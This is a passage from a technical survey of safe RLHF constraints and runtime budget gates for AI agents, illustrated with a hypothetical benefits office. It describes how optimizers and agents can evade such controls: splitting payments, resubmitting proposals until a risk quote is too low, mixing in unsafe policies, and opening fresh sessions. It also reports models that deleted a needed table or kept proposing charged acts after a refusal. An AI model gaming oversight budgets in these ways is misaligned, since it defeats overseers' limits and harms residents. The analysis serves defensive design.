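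Under RePO, the multiplier λ can rise but never fall. The usual theory of multipliers assumes *Slater's condition*, which requires that some policy keep the cost strictly below the limit. No policy can meet that condition here, because the limit is zero and an average positive cost can't be below zero. Peng and colleagues instead let λ grow to a maximum of 15 for Alpaca and 80 for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Once λ reaches its maximum, a large enough gain in reward can again outweigh a small harm.

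The table shows how the trained models did. The cost model and GPT-4o judged replies to different, overlapping sets of prompts.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by the cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before safety training | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Before safety training | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
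| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

The Safe RLHF version of Llama averaged well below the cap, yet 23% of its replies were unsafe by the same scores that the cap used. RePO reduced this share without making the models less helpful, but it didn't come close to meeting its stated requirement of no unsafe replies. GPT-4o's judgments are the better check, because the cost model in the table also guided the training.

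### Errors that cancel between rounds of training

Researchers in learning theory found the same fault in how they measured safety during training. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, studied a system that follows a possibly different policy in each of *K* episodes. If the policy in episode *k* has expected cost *V*ₖ and the cap is *d*, there are two ways to total the violations:

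- weak total: Σ (*V*ₖ − *d*)
- strong total: Σ max(*V*ₖ − *d*, 0)

Suppose the office's AI trains on 100 simulated years with a cap of ten wrongful cut-offs a year, and alternates each year between a policy that causes 20 and one that causes none. The weak total is zero, because each safe year cancels an unsafe one. The strong total is 500, because it counts the ten cut-offs over the cap in each of the 50 unsafe years and ignores the safe ones. Efroni and colleagues proved that some methods based on linear programming keep the strong total growing more slowly than the number of episodes. For methods that adjust a multiplier, which need less computation, they could prove this only for the weak total and left the strong one as an open question.

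Multiplier methods alternate in this way. While the penalty on harm is low, the policy starts violating the constraint. The penalty then rises until the policy overcorrects, and the resulting safe period lowers it again. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, simulated this in a small random problem with five states and five actions. The standard method kept moving in and out of violation, and a higher learning rate only made it do so faster.

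They damped the swings by shrinking the multiplier slightly in every round and giving the policy a small reward for keeping its choices varied. They proved that, with these changes, the strong total grows no faster than about *K*^0.93. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) had already proved a better rate, about √*K*, for a slower method. But that method requires designers to have a policy they already know is safe, and to know by what margin. The office might have such a policy, for example sending every proposed stoppage to a caseworker.

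*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) then reached √*K* with an efficient method. Its multiplier has two settings, zero when the estimated cost is within the cap and a large fixed value when it isn't. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average violation per episode after a million episodes is 0.001 at this rate and 0.38 at Müller and colleagues' slower one. Bringing it down to 0.01 takes 10,000 episodes at the faster rate and about 4 × 10^28 at the slower one. Müller and colleagues' simulations did better than their bound, however.

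If the strong total grows slowly, most episodes come close to meeting the cap. Not all of them can, because a system that starts out not knowing which acts cause harm has to try some of them. This is a good reason to train the office's AI on simulated residents.

Once training ends, the office will run a single policy, so its safety depends on whether training stopped at a safe point in the swing. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for this final policy, including in some problems with too many states to list. In small problems, the paper's analysis also reduces the training needed. Halving the permitted error multiplies the number of episodes by about 64, compared with about 16,000 in the earlier analysis.

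All of these results still measure a policy's safety by *V*ₖ, which is an average over everything that might happen in an episode. The strong total stops a safe policy from offsetting an unsafe one, but it doesn't stop a single policy from treating some residents very safely and others badly.

### Mixing a safe policy with an unsafe one

Many of the earlier guarantees applied to a *mixture policy*, which draws one of the policies from training at random and follows it. In the office's 100 simulated years, the mixture causes ten wrongful cut-offs on average, which meets the cap. But half the time the office is running the policy that causes 20.

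An optimizer may also choose to mix when a steadier policy is available. Suppose it has these options, with a cap of ten expected wrongful cut-offs a year:

| Policy | Expected cut-offs | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 100 |
| Moderate | 10 | 112 |
| Careless | 40 | 160 |
| Careless with probability 1/4, otherwise careful | 10 | 115 |

The mixture saves three hours more than the moderate policy, so an expected-cost limit favours it. In general, if the safe policy costs *a*, the unsafe one costs *b* and the cap *d* lies between them, the optimizer can use the unsafe policy with probability

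*q* = (*d* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*)

This gives the two thirds in Peng and colleagues' example, where *a* is −10, *b* is 5 and *d* is zero. The lower the safe policy's cost, the more often the optimizer can use the unsafe one. Efroni and colleagues point out that the best policy under an expected-cost limit may have to randomize, so mixing is not a defect of a particular algorithm.

The mixture's effect on residents depends on how the office makes the draw. If it draws once each January, every year has a one in four chance of being careless. If it draws separately for each resident, about 250 of them get careless treatment every year. Everyone faces a 1% risk before the draw, but those 250 face a 4% risk afterwards. The AI could also replace the random number with something that splits the residents in the same proportions, such as their neighbourhood, without necessarily changing the expected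 total.

A limit prevents this if each policy the system might draw has to meet it, assuming that policy is the one drawn. The careless policy then fails, however rarely the system would use it. If every policy meets the limit, mixing them is harmless, at least for the expected total.

### A fixed penalty above the cap

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximizes:

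average reward − λ × max(average cost − *d*, 0)

The penalty is zero as long as the average stays within the cap. This avoids the trouble in Ramirez and colleagues' cosine problem, where a fixed coefficient pushed the answer to one end or the other. With a limit of 0.6 in that problem, this type of penalty gives the right answer for any λ above 2.

Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough λ keeps the excess over the cap below any chosen size. As with Bajgar and Horenovsky's penalty, the necessary λ depends on how large rewards can get. Pandit and colleagues' algorithm doesn't use that figure. They choose a moderate λ by experiment, so the theorem may not cover the models they train.

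CS-RLHF still limits the average cost. Pandit and colleagues enforce safety "in expectation (not per-sample)" because they expect a limit on every reply to make training brittle. For two replies with costs of −10 and +5, RePO sets the negative cost to zero before averaging, which gives 2.5. CS-RLHF averages first, which gives −2.5, and then sets that to zero, so the unsafe reply incurs no penalty.

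The new cost model may do more than the new penalty to stop safe replies from offsetting unsafe ones. Pandit and colleagues trained this classifier on 2,500 examples labelled safe or unsafe, and it scores each reply from 0 to 1. Since no reply can score below 0, a very safe reply can offset little. If the average score is capped at 0.1, at most a fifth of replies can score 0.5 or more, however safe the others are. But a tenth of all replies could still score 1, the least safe score.

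Pandit and colleagues also found serious errors in the older cost model, which was trained mainly on comparisons. When people compare two harmless replies, they still have to label one as more harmful, and training can push its score into the unsafe range. The model also reacted to individual words. When a reply told a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick, and to call a locksmith instead, the model rated it unsafe. The older model classified only 94 of 1,000 replies from a Safe RLHF model as safe. The new one classified 786 as safe, and human reviewers agreed on 714 of those.

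On 120 new *jailbreak* prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe replies and Safe RLHF gave 22, according to the CS-RLHF cost model. Human judges compared replies to 1,172 prompts and found CS-RLHF less harmful in 677 cases and Safe RLHF in 455. CS-RLHF changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these comparisons can't show how much either contributed.

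### Comparing whole distributions

A more ambitious approach is to compare the new policy's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference policy, usually the model before safety training. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). It first sorts each policy's replies from lowest to highest cost. The *quantile* *Q*(*q*) is the cost a fraction *q* of the way through that order, so the worst 5% of replies cost at least *Q*(0.95). The new policy is safer in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance* if its cost is no higher than the reference policy's at any position.

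Dominance would stop cheap improvements in ordinary replies from paying for worse extremes. It is hard to optimize directly, however, so RAD's stated constraint adds up the improvements and requires the sum to reach a target κ:

∫ max(*Q*ref(*q*) − *Q*new(*q*), 0) d*q* ≥ κ, for *q* from 0 to 1

RePO counts only what is unsafe. This formula counts only what has become safer, and ignores any position where the cost has gone up. The table shows two policies that exploit this, with a target of 10:

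| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of most replies | 0 (95% of them) | −20 (95%) | −20 (99%) |
| Cost of the worst replies | 10 (5%) | 100 (5%) | 500 (1%) |
| Average cost | 0.5 | −14 | −14.8 |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | 100 | 84 |
| Sum of improvements, all positions | | 19 | 20.2 |
| Sum of improvements, worst 5% only | | 0 | 24 |

Policy A passes, although its worst replies are ten times as harmful as before. It reduces harm by 20 in 95% of replies, which averages to 19 across all replies, and the increase of 90 in the other 5% isn't counted.

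RAD's constraint is weaker than a limit on the average cost. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the fall in average cost equals the sum of the improvements minus the sum of the deteriorations. The improvements must be at least as large as the fall in the average, so any policy that lowers the average by κ passes. In their experiments, the reference policy had an average cost of about zero, κ was 10, and the Safe RLHF comparison had a cap of −10, so every policy that met the cap would also have met RAD's constraint. But a policy can meet RAD's constraint while raising the average cost. If half of the replies improve by 20 and the other half get worse by 30, the improvements come to 10 when averaged over all replies, and the policy passes even though the average cost has risen by 5.

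RAD can also give more weight to some positions than to others. If only the worst 5% count, the weighting matches CVaR, and Policy A fails because none of its worst replies improved. Policy B still passes because increases don't count, even within the worst 5%. Four fifths of those replies improve by 30, which contributes 24 to the weighted total, while the remaining fifth get worse by 490. Policy B's CVaR rises from 10 to 84 under a constraint that designers would choose to lower CVaR.

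Chittepu and colleagues state that the constraint guarantees the full reduction only if no position gets worse, and they report that deteriorations typically shrink towards zero as training converges. Designers who don't want to depend on that could cap the deteriorations directly:

∫ max(*Q*new(*q*) − *Q*ref(*q*), 0) d*q* ≤ 0

This requires true dominance, and improvements elsewhere can't help to meet it.

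In tests on Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, the cost model used in training rated 55% of replies safe before safety training and 93% safe after Safe RLHF. RAD reached 97% with the CVaR weighting and 92% with equal weights. The CVaR version's worst replies had lower costs than Safe RLHF's, as intended, but its average cost was higher. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version's reply in 29% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 25%. With equal weights, RAD won 38% and lost 40%. These gaps are small compared with the variation between the three training runs, so the evidence for an advantage outside the training data is weak.

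### Choosing among finished replies

Because retraining a model is expensive, some developers prefer to select among its replies instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the Safe RLHF limit to this approach with a method called LARA. For each prompt, the model generates several replies, and the system sends the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. The developers find λ beforehand on a small set of prompts. A simple search is enough because, in the underlying theory, raising λ never raises the average cost.

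For Llama 3.2 3B, the search gave λ = 0.6. Lower values broke the cap on average cost, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. LARA balanced helpfulness and safety better than the other methods that left the model unchanged, but not as well as Safe RLHF. When GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, changing λ, even to zero, made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scoring models.

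LARA lets safe behaviour compensate for unsafe behaviour, as does the limit it copies, because it applies the same penalty per unit of cost, λ, to every prompt. Suppose the model writes a safe reply with reward 3 and cost −4, and an unsafe reply with reward 9 and cost 5. At λ = 0.6, the safe reply scores 5.4 and the unsafe one scores 6, so the system sends the unsafe reply even though a safe one is available. The system could easily avoid this by discarding every reply with a positive cost before comparing the rest, and refusing if none remained, much as Kim and colleagues' framework does with its safety classifier.

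### When one group bears the violations

In a benefits office, safe treatment of some people can offset unsafe treatment of others. Suppose the cost model gives −1 to the AI's treatment of each of 950 residents and +19 to its treatment of each of the 50 who need an interpreter. The average over all 1,000 is zero, so the office meets a cap of zero while it wrongs everybody in the smaller group. Nozick's argument rules out this kind of offsetting between people, but a developer can introduce it just by averaging over a batch of prompts.

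Counting only positive costs exposes this case, because the average becomes 0.95 instead of zero. But if the office allows some positive cost, the whole allowance can still go to one group, as with any shared budget. Dominance doesn't prevent this either, because it compares sorted lists of costs, which don't record whose costs they are. Suppose the old system wrongly cut off 20 residents a year, spread evenly, so one of them needed an interpreter. The new system cuts off ten, all of whom need one. No cost in the new list is higher than the cost at the same position in the old list, yet the risk for people who need an interpreter has risen from 2% to 20%.

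The existing methods can give each group, or each resident, a separate constraint with its own multiplier, and Müller and colleagues' 2024 proof covers any number of constraints. Efroni and colleagues define the strong total as the largest over all the constraints, so one group's margin can't cancel another's violations. The same formula works for a person if the system first adds up that person's positive costs from every decision.

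Small groups are harder to protect in training. In a batch of 128 replies, the 50 residents who need an interpreter would account for about six, and a group of five residents for fewer than one on average. A multiplier for the smaller group would adjust slowly, and mostly in response to noise. Designers also have to list the groups, and an optimizer can move violations onto people who share a trait nobody listed, such as having two surnames. Limits for each resident need no list, but they leave even less data for each estimate.

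None of these limits protects a group if the cost model fails to detect harm to it. For example, a model trained on complaints in English may score a wrongful cut-off as safe when the resident complains in another language. The positive cost for that resident is then zero, and so is the penalty, whichever method the office uses.

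## Charging a running agent's actions against a budget

Training can make an AI less likely to propose a harmful act, but it guarantees little about any single act after deployment. Developers can add a gate, a separate program that assigns a charge to each act the AI proposes and deducts it from a budget before the act is carried out. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes such a gate, which uses methods from insurance.

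### Pricing an act before it happens

Chen's gate, the Actuarial Action Interface, sits between a language model and its tools. The model has no passwords of its own, so it can only propose acts. Each proposal goes through three steps:

1. *Quote*: the gate translates the proposal into a standard form and estimates a *reserve*, the amount of budget the act will use up. Nothing outside the gate changes yet.
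2. *Bind*: if the remaining budget covers the reserve, the gate deducts it and issues a permit for that one act. Otherwise, it substitutes a safer act or asks a human.
3. *Commit*: the gate checks that the situation hasn't changed since the quote, then carries out the act. If it has changed, the permit is void.

The reserve measures how much riskier the act is than a *safe default*, a weaker act that the contract names in advance, plus a margin for error. Fixing the default beforehand stops an operator from choosing whichever comparison makes an act look cheap. The default depends on which of seven classes the act belongs to:

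| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up an order | The act itself |
| Add | Save an internal note | The act itself |
| Modify | Change an address | Record the change without applying it |
| Destroy | Delete a database table | Log the proposal |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon | The act itself |
| Large payment | Issue a refund | Draft it for human approval |
| Outside commitment | Email a customer | Pass it to a human |

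Where the act is its own safe default, the difference is zero and the act is free.

These classes suit a company's losses better than a person's rights. Stopping a benefit moves no money and only changes a database entry that the office can later restore, so it would probably count as a modification, the same class as correcting an address. The office would have to define loss as harm to residents, since a wrongful cut-off saves it money.

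Charging only the difference also leaves out the risk of the default itself. If payments lapse by mistake in 0.02% of cases when the AI does nothing, then with 10,000 decisions a year, two expected wrongful cut-offs are never charged to the budget.

### A reserve that only shrinks

The gate deducts the reserve, whatever loss follows. If a refund with a reserve of 200 causes no loss, the 200 doesn't return to the budget. Chen keeps a record of the unused amount, which could help set later prices.

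Some reserves will turn out too low. *Alpha-spending* limits this by treating the chance of error as a budget too. If α is the total chance of error that the operator accepts over *T* acts, each act *s* gets a share αₛ:

P(loss from act *s* ≤ reserve for act *s*) ≥ 1 − αₛ, with α₁ + … + α_T ≤ α

By the union bound, total losses then never exceed total reserves during the run, with probability at least 1 − α. Chen's main experiments use equal shares of α/*T*.

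This guarantee works better for sums of money than for all-or-nothing violations. Suppose each act has a 0.1% chance of causing a wrongful cut-off, and α is 5%. Over 50 acts, each act's share of α is 0.1%, so a reserve of zero already meets the condition, for the same reason that VaR ignores rare harms. Chen's prices need not fall to zero here, because they can include an entropic charge, which rises steeply with the size of a rare harm. Over 10,000 acts, each share is only 0.0005%, so every reserve must cover a whole cut-off. A budget of ten cut-offs would then allow only ten acts, although they would cause only 0.01 cut-offs on average. The office can avoid this jump from reserving nothing to reserving a whole cut-off by charging each act directly for its probability of causing a violation.

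### Results in four settings

Chen tested the gate on a simulated refund desk with five scenarios, on recorded database work by three language models, and on recorded retail and airline runs from τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. The table shows the smallest budget at which the gate released half of the authority the agents requested. In most of the settings, more consequential acts count for more of that authority.

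| Setting | Runs or scenarios | Budget needed to release half |
|---|---|---|
| Refund desk | 5 | 289 |
| Retail | 30 | 576 |
| Airline | 30 | 1,014 |
| Database | 360 | 6,457 |

The highest figure is 22 times the lowest. One passage in the paper puts the database figure above 8,000, the largest budget tested, but it also reports that 55% was released at that budget, which fits the 6,457 in the table. Chen attributes the range to how hard the worst acts in each setting are to undo. The range also depends on the losses Chen assigned to those acts, so an office couldn't simply reuse a budget set for another kind of work.

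In the refund desk simulation, a fixed cap on each act released 75% of the authority, with an average loss of $287. The gate, with a budget of 700, released 77%, with an average loss of $147. Losses include the cost of wrongly refusing a customer, because otherwise a gate that blocked everything would have scored best.

In the database runs, deleting a table required a reserve of about 6,400. No run deleted a table with a budget of up to 6,250. At 6,500, 53% of runs did, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. An office that wants to protect a right therefore needs a limit that always blocks a near-certain violation, however much of the total budget is left.

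### What the models did after a refusal

Chen also ran three models live on a real database. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to delete rows marked stale. Each model attempted each task five times under each combination of rules and budget.

With a budget of 500, the gate prevented the whole loss ($1,350 for the table and $700 for the rows) in all 30 runs, though a call to one model failed in one of them. This mainly confirms that the software works, because the harmful acts needed reserves of more than 5,000. With a budget of 6,500, both GPT models deleted the table every time. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two of five runs and never proposed the deletion in the other three.

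After a first refusal, the models kept proposing acts that carried a charge. The table gives the average number of further proposals per run with a budget of 500:

| Model | Retire a table | Clear stale rows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The order reverses between the tasks, and with five runs each, the differences are uncertain. Chen draws no general ranking from them.

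Repeated proposals give an optimizer more chances to find an act for which the gate's quote is too low. If each quote has an independent 1% chance of being too low, 20 different proposals have an 18% chance of producing at least one that is. An error allowance that covers only approved acts can fail to account for this, because the gate is more likely to approve acts with low quotes. The office should therefore spread the allowance over every quote, or limit how many quotes the AI may request for the same case.

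### One large payment as many small ones

The first version of Chen's contract required no reserve for small payments. In a stress test with a budget of 500, the gate refused a $500 refund because it needed a reserve of 675, but it approved ten $50 coupons, which also total $500, because none of them needed a reserve.

Chen's revised contract adds up what a merchant pays the same customer over a rolling period and sets the total reserve at:

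1.5 × max(total paid − 50, 0)

The first $50 coupon still adds no charge, but each later one adds 75, so ten add 675, the same as the refund. A budget of 500 would still cover the first seven coupons, worth $350. Chen therefore has the gate calculate the charge for a whole bundle before it approves any part. This works only if the gate can identify which coupons belong together, but that limitation matters little here, because a single refund of $350 would also pass, with the same reserve of 450.

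The general result is in a companion paper. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines an *accounting boundary* (an "underwriting boundary" in the paper) as the unit within which the gate adds acts together, such as one legal entity, one period and one type of act. If *E* is the total exposure so far and Φ(*E*) is the total charge for it, an act that adds Δ costs:

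Φ(*E* + Δ) − Φ(*E*)

This method also kept steep penalties from rewarding operators for splitting their acts. The charges for a series of acts add up to the final Φ minus the initial Φ, no matter how an operator splits the acts within the boundary.

The algebra is simple, but it holds only under certain assumptions. The gate must detect every addition to the exposure and update the total before it calculates the risk of the next act. The risk must also depend only on that total and on outside facts that splitting can't reset. Chen warns that this last condition "fails by default for naive boundary designs". It could easily fail in the office, where a second unanswered letter may matter more than the first. A resident's risk would then depend on the order of events, which a simple count of letters wouldn't capture.

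The theorem also does not limit what happens across boundaries. In the revised refund contract, each customer has a separate free $50, so a shop's agent could give 1,000 customers $50 each, or $50,000 in total, without using any of its reserve.

### New accounts, sub-agents and fresh sessions

Two agents within the same boundary share one balance, and the gate's bookkeeping prevents them from spending the same amount twice. A new account or session is safe only if it joins an existing boundary, because one that opens a new boundary starts with a fresh allowance. The foundations paper leaves this problem to the design of the boundaries.

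In *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) assumes that the *operator*, the company that runs the agent, will arrange its business to pay as little as possible. Chen therefore proposes adding up all acts under *common control*, whichever account, session or agent carries them out.

In Chen's example, an operator divides $1,000 of refunds among ten sessions. Each session charges 50% of any amount above $100, so ten refunds of $100 incur no charge. When the sessions are under common control, a combined rule drops the $100 exemption and charges the operator 50% of the full $1,000, or $500, however it divides the refunds. Dropping the exemption also removes the benefit of spreading payments over many customers.

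Chen proves that dividing actions among accounts, sessions or agents never lowers the combined charge. The proof assumes that the contract can identify everything under common control, and that the operator can't avoid charges by relabelling acts or working through related parties. Most of the practical difficulty lies in meeting these conditions. The example is a calculation, and the May stress tests didn't cover new accounts or sub-agents.

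In a related result, the penalty needed to deter false reports depends on the chance of detecting them. If an operator gains $200 by misreporting which model it uses, and the insurer has a 30% chance of noticing, the penalty must be at least $200 / 0.3, or about $667. As the chance of detection falls towards zero, the necessary penalty grows without limit. An account that nobody can trace to its owner creates the same problem.

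Chen's overall guarantee covers five ways of gaming the contract: splitting, moving acts between boundaries, misreporting the model, choosing the safe default after seeing the price, and using a model whose malformed commands fail before the gate can price them. The guarantee doesn't cover an operator who influences the data behind the prices, which Chen names as an open problem.

Fees and penalties deter a company that wants to keep its money, but they may have no effect on an AI trained only to raise its score, unless its training counts them against that score. The office's AI therefore has to be blocked from taking any action that its remaining budget doesn't cover.

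### Limits that can't borrow from each other

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) combines per-action and total limits for AI agents. It mainly addresses *prompt injection*, in which text that an agent reads, such as a web page, contains hidden instructions from an attacker. Before each task, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as at most $200 per transfer or three emails in total. A program then checks every action against these limits and tracks each total separately, so sending fewer emails doesn't allow a larger transfer.

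RATION also sets softer limits based on past runs of similar tasks. By default, these limits are the 95th percentiles of the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact outsiders, and the amount of text processed.

On AgentDyn, a test set of open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time without any defence. Per-action limits from the user's request reduced this to 22.4%, and adding totals from the request reduced it to 9.1%. Adding a list of permitted tools brought it to 5.9%, and adding the softer totals brought it to 1.4%. That last step also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. The totals helped much less on a set of telecom tasks, where totals from the request reduced the attack success rate from 17.2% to 14.7% and the softer totals made no further difference.

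Protecting a right would require firmer limits than RATION's. When an agent reaches a soft limit, RATION pauses the action, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the limit by half. After six interruptions, a limit of 20 calls rises to about 228. The totals also reset with each task, so if the office treated its 10,000 decisions as separate tasks, no total would carry over from one to the next. Finally, RATION counts actions, not harm, so a limit of three stoppages would count rightful and wrongful stoppages alike.

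In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) divide an AI system's risk among its data, hardware and models, give each a budget, and require the total risk to stay within the total budget. They concede that "an excess in one component may be offset by unused budget in another". For example, with budgets of 4, 2 and 4, risks of 1, 8 and 1 stay within the total of 10, even though the hardware risk is four times its budget.

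Banerjee and Raju therefore also limit each component separately. Their stated goal is a joint chance constraint:

P(every component stays within its budget at each of the next *T* steps) ≥ 1 − δ

Under this constraint, a safe component or step can't make up for an unsafe one. But the allowance δ applies afresh as the *T*-step window moves forward, so the risk over the system's whole life can be much higher than δ. Banerjee and Raju present the constraint as a goal that the system can meet only under further conditions, including well-calibrated estimates. Their budgets also cover parts of a machine, so a system could keep all three components within budget while one resident bore most of the risk. Protecting a right requires a separate budget for each person.

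### A budget for the benefits office

Let one *point* stand for a 1 in 10,000 chance that one resident suffers a wrongful cut-off. The office could set these rules for any period of 12 months:

- All decisions together may use at most 10,000 points, which is one expected wrongful cut-off.
- No resident may bear more than 20 points, a risk of 0.2%.
- Every charge counts for 12 months, whatever happens after the decision.

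The gate charges each decision its full risk, given everything the office knows at the time, and doesn't subtract the risk of a default. Both the office's balance and the resident's must cover the charge. If either falls short, the payment continues while a caseworker looks at the file. One resident's year might go like this:

| Proposed decision | Charge | Result | Resident's balance |
|---|---|---|---|
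| Start of the period | | | 20 |
| Eight routine payments | 1.6 | Approved | 18.4 |
| Ask for documents | 4 | Approved | 14.4 |
| Stop the payment because no reply came | 500 | Refused | 14.4 |
| Stop the payment after the resident confirms a move abroad | 10 | Approved | 4.4 |

Suppose the office's 10,000 decisions consist of 9,000 routine ones at 0.2 points each, 600 requests for documents at 4 points each and 400 stoppages at 10 points each. They use 1,800, 2,400 and 4,000 points, or 8,200 in total. Exempting routine decisions from the budget, as Chen's first contract did with small payments, would leave more than a fifth of this risk uncounted. The office should also reserve 1,800 points for routine decisions, because continuing a payment is the fallback and must remain possible after the rest of the budget is used up.

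The personal limit restricts the 50 residents who need an interpreter to 1,000 points combined. The office's total limit of 10,000 points restrains plans like switching off the old payment system, which would add only 10 points per resident but use it all up.

The personal balance belongs to the resident, so a new account, session or sub-agent brings no new allowance. If the AI divides a case closure into five steps of 8 points each, the gate blocks the third. This works only if the office links duplicate files and every agent has to go through the gate. A stoppage that a caseworker approves on the AI's advice should also count against the balance, at whatever risk remains after the caseworker's check. Otherwise the AI could pass its risk to caseworkers too busy to look closely.

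The office should return a charge only if it never carried out the decision. If it also returned charges for stoppages that turned out to be harmless, the balance would hardly fall until somebody was wrongly cut off. It could stay nearly full through most of 1,000 stoppages at 10 points each, even though together they would have a 63% chance of wronging at least one resident. The office can still use good results to improve its estimates for later charges.

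When the office learns that, through bad luck, it has wrongly stopped a payment, the gate should treat leaving the payment stopped as a new decision. That decision carries close to 10,000 points, far above any resident's limit, so the office has to restore the payment.

When this budget runs low, the office will keep paying some people who are no longer entitled, because it can't stop their payments safely enough. The budget also depends on accurate charges. If the true risks are three times the gate's estimates, the ledger will still show 8,200 points, while the office wrongly cuts off about two and a half people a year.

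## Estimating the risk and checking that the limit holds

Random errors in the gate's risk estimates can be harmful even though some estimates will be too high and others too low, because an optimizer tends to select plans that look both useful and safe. Some of those plans look safe only because their risk estimates are too low.

### Why the chosen plan looks safer than it is

Suppose the office's AI has drawn up 100 plans for handling unanswered letters, each with a true 2% risk of a violation per case. The cap is 1%, so the office should reject them all. The office tests each plan on 200 simulated cases. The probability that a given plan has no violations is 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, but the probability that at least one of the 100 has none is 83%. The AI can then propose a plan that had no violations in testing but carries twice the permitted risk, even if all the results were reported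 accurately.

The simplest remedy is to test the plan on independent validation data, meaning cases that played no part in choosing it. The selection didn't change the plan's true risk, so a new test of 200 cases contains four violations on average and has no violations only 1.8% of the time.

This protection weakens if the AI can keep submitting plans. If the office rejects the plan and keeps testing others with the same risk, the chance that at least one of the first 50 passes is 59%. The office can allow for this by dividing a total chance of error among the tests, as in Chen's alpha-spending. A single plan needs 299 clean trials to keep the chance of approving it at no more than 5% if its risk exceeds the 1% cap. If the AI may submit up to ten plans, each needs 528 clean trials to keep the total chance of such an error within 5%.

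The office could instead run enough original trials to account for choosing among all 100 plans, much as Lu and Yi's certificates cover every policy at once. That would take 757 trials per plan, or 75,700 in total, compared with 20,299 for searching with 200 trials per plan and then testing one finalist on 299 new cases.

### Safety margins and worst-case distributions

A larger training sample doesn't by itself ensure that the limit holds. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) studies an optimizer that must keep average harm within a cap but can only estimate that average from a sample of cases. If allowing more harm increases the benefit, the optimizer settles on a solution where the sample average equals the cap, so the true average may be above or below it. Under standard conditions, a larger sample makes any excess smaller,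 but the probability that the true average exceeds the cap approaches one half as the sample grows.

One remedy is a safety margin. A single margin for all policies has to cover the largest error that any of them might have, so it is usually too strict for the rest. A margin can instead depend on how variable each policy's harm is:

average harm in the sample + *z* × (standard deviation / √*n*) ≤ cap

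Here *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 10,000 cases and a 1% cap, a policy may have at most 84 violations in the sample instead of 100.

This kind of margin usually makes the problem non-convex, so Xue and colleagues use a *distributionally robust* limit, which has to hold for every probability distribution in a set around the sample. The sample weights all 10,000 cases equally, and the cap applies to the worst reweighting within a certain distance of equal weights. For a policy with 84 violations, the worst reweighting counts each violation about 18% more heavily, which raises the rate from 0.84% to 0.99%. The result is almost the same as with the margin, but the problem is easier to solve.

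They tested the method on a classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with a cap on the difference between its positive predictions for men and for women. Ordinary training broke the cap on new data about half the time. With the method set to 95%, the cap held about as often as intended, and the classifier's error rate rose by about 2%.

The method has two weaknesses as a way to protect rights. First, reweighting can't add an event that the sample doesn't contain, so a plan with no violations in 200 trials still has a worst-case rate of zero. Second, if each of the 1,000 residents has a separate limit and the AI only just meets each limit at 95% confidence, it will break about 50 of them. Making it 95% likely that all 1,000 hold would require a *z* of about 3.9, which more than doubles the margin, and the office has very little data on any one resident.

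### How many clean trials a small risk needs

A bound for rare violations has to allow for events that nobody has observed yet. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of no violations in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A clean record of *n* trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below roughly 3/*n*. A cap of 0.1% needs about 3,000 clean trials, and a cap of 0.01% needs about 30,000. (The scenario approach also gives sample sizes that allow for unseen events, but only for convex problems.)

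The table applies this to the benefits office's budget, assuming that auditors check every case:

| What the office wants to confirm | Limit | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of one stoppage | 0.1% | 3,000 | 7.5 years |
| Risk of one request for documents | 0.04% | 7,500 | 12.5 years |
| Risk of one routine payment | 0.002% | 150,000 | 17 years |
| A resident's risk over a year, all residents pooled | 0.2% | 1,500 resident-years | 1.5 years |
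| The same, for the 50 who need an interpreter | 0.2% | 1,500 resident-years | 30 years |

Pooling the residents saves time but can hide a risk to a few of them. Suppose people who need an interpreter face a 2% risk each year, ten times the limit, and everyone else faces none. A pooled test over 1,500 resident-years would still record no violations 22% of the time.

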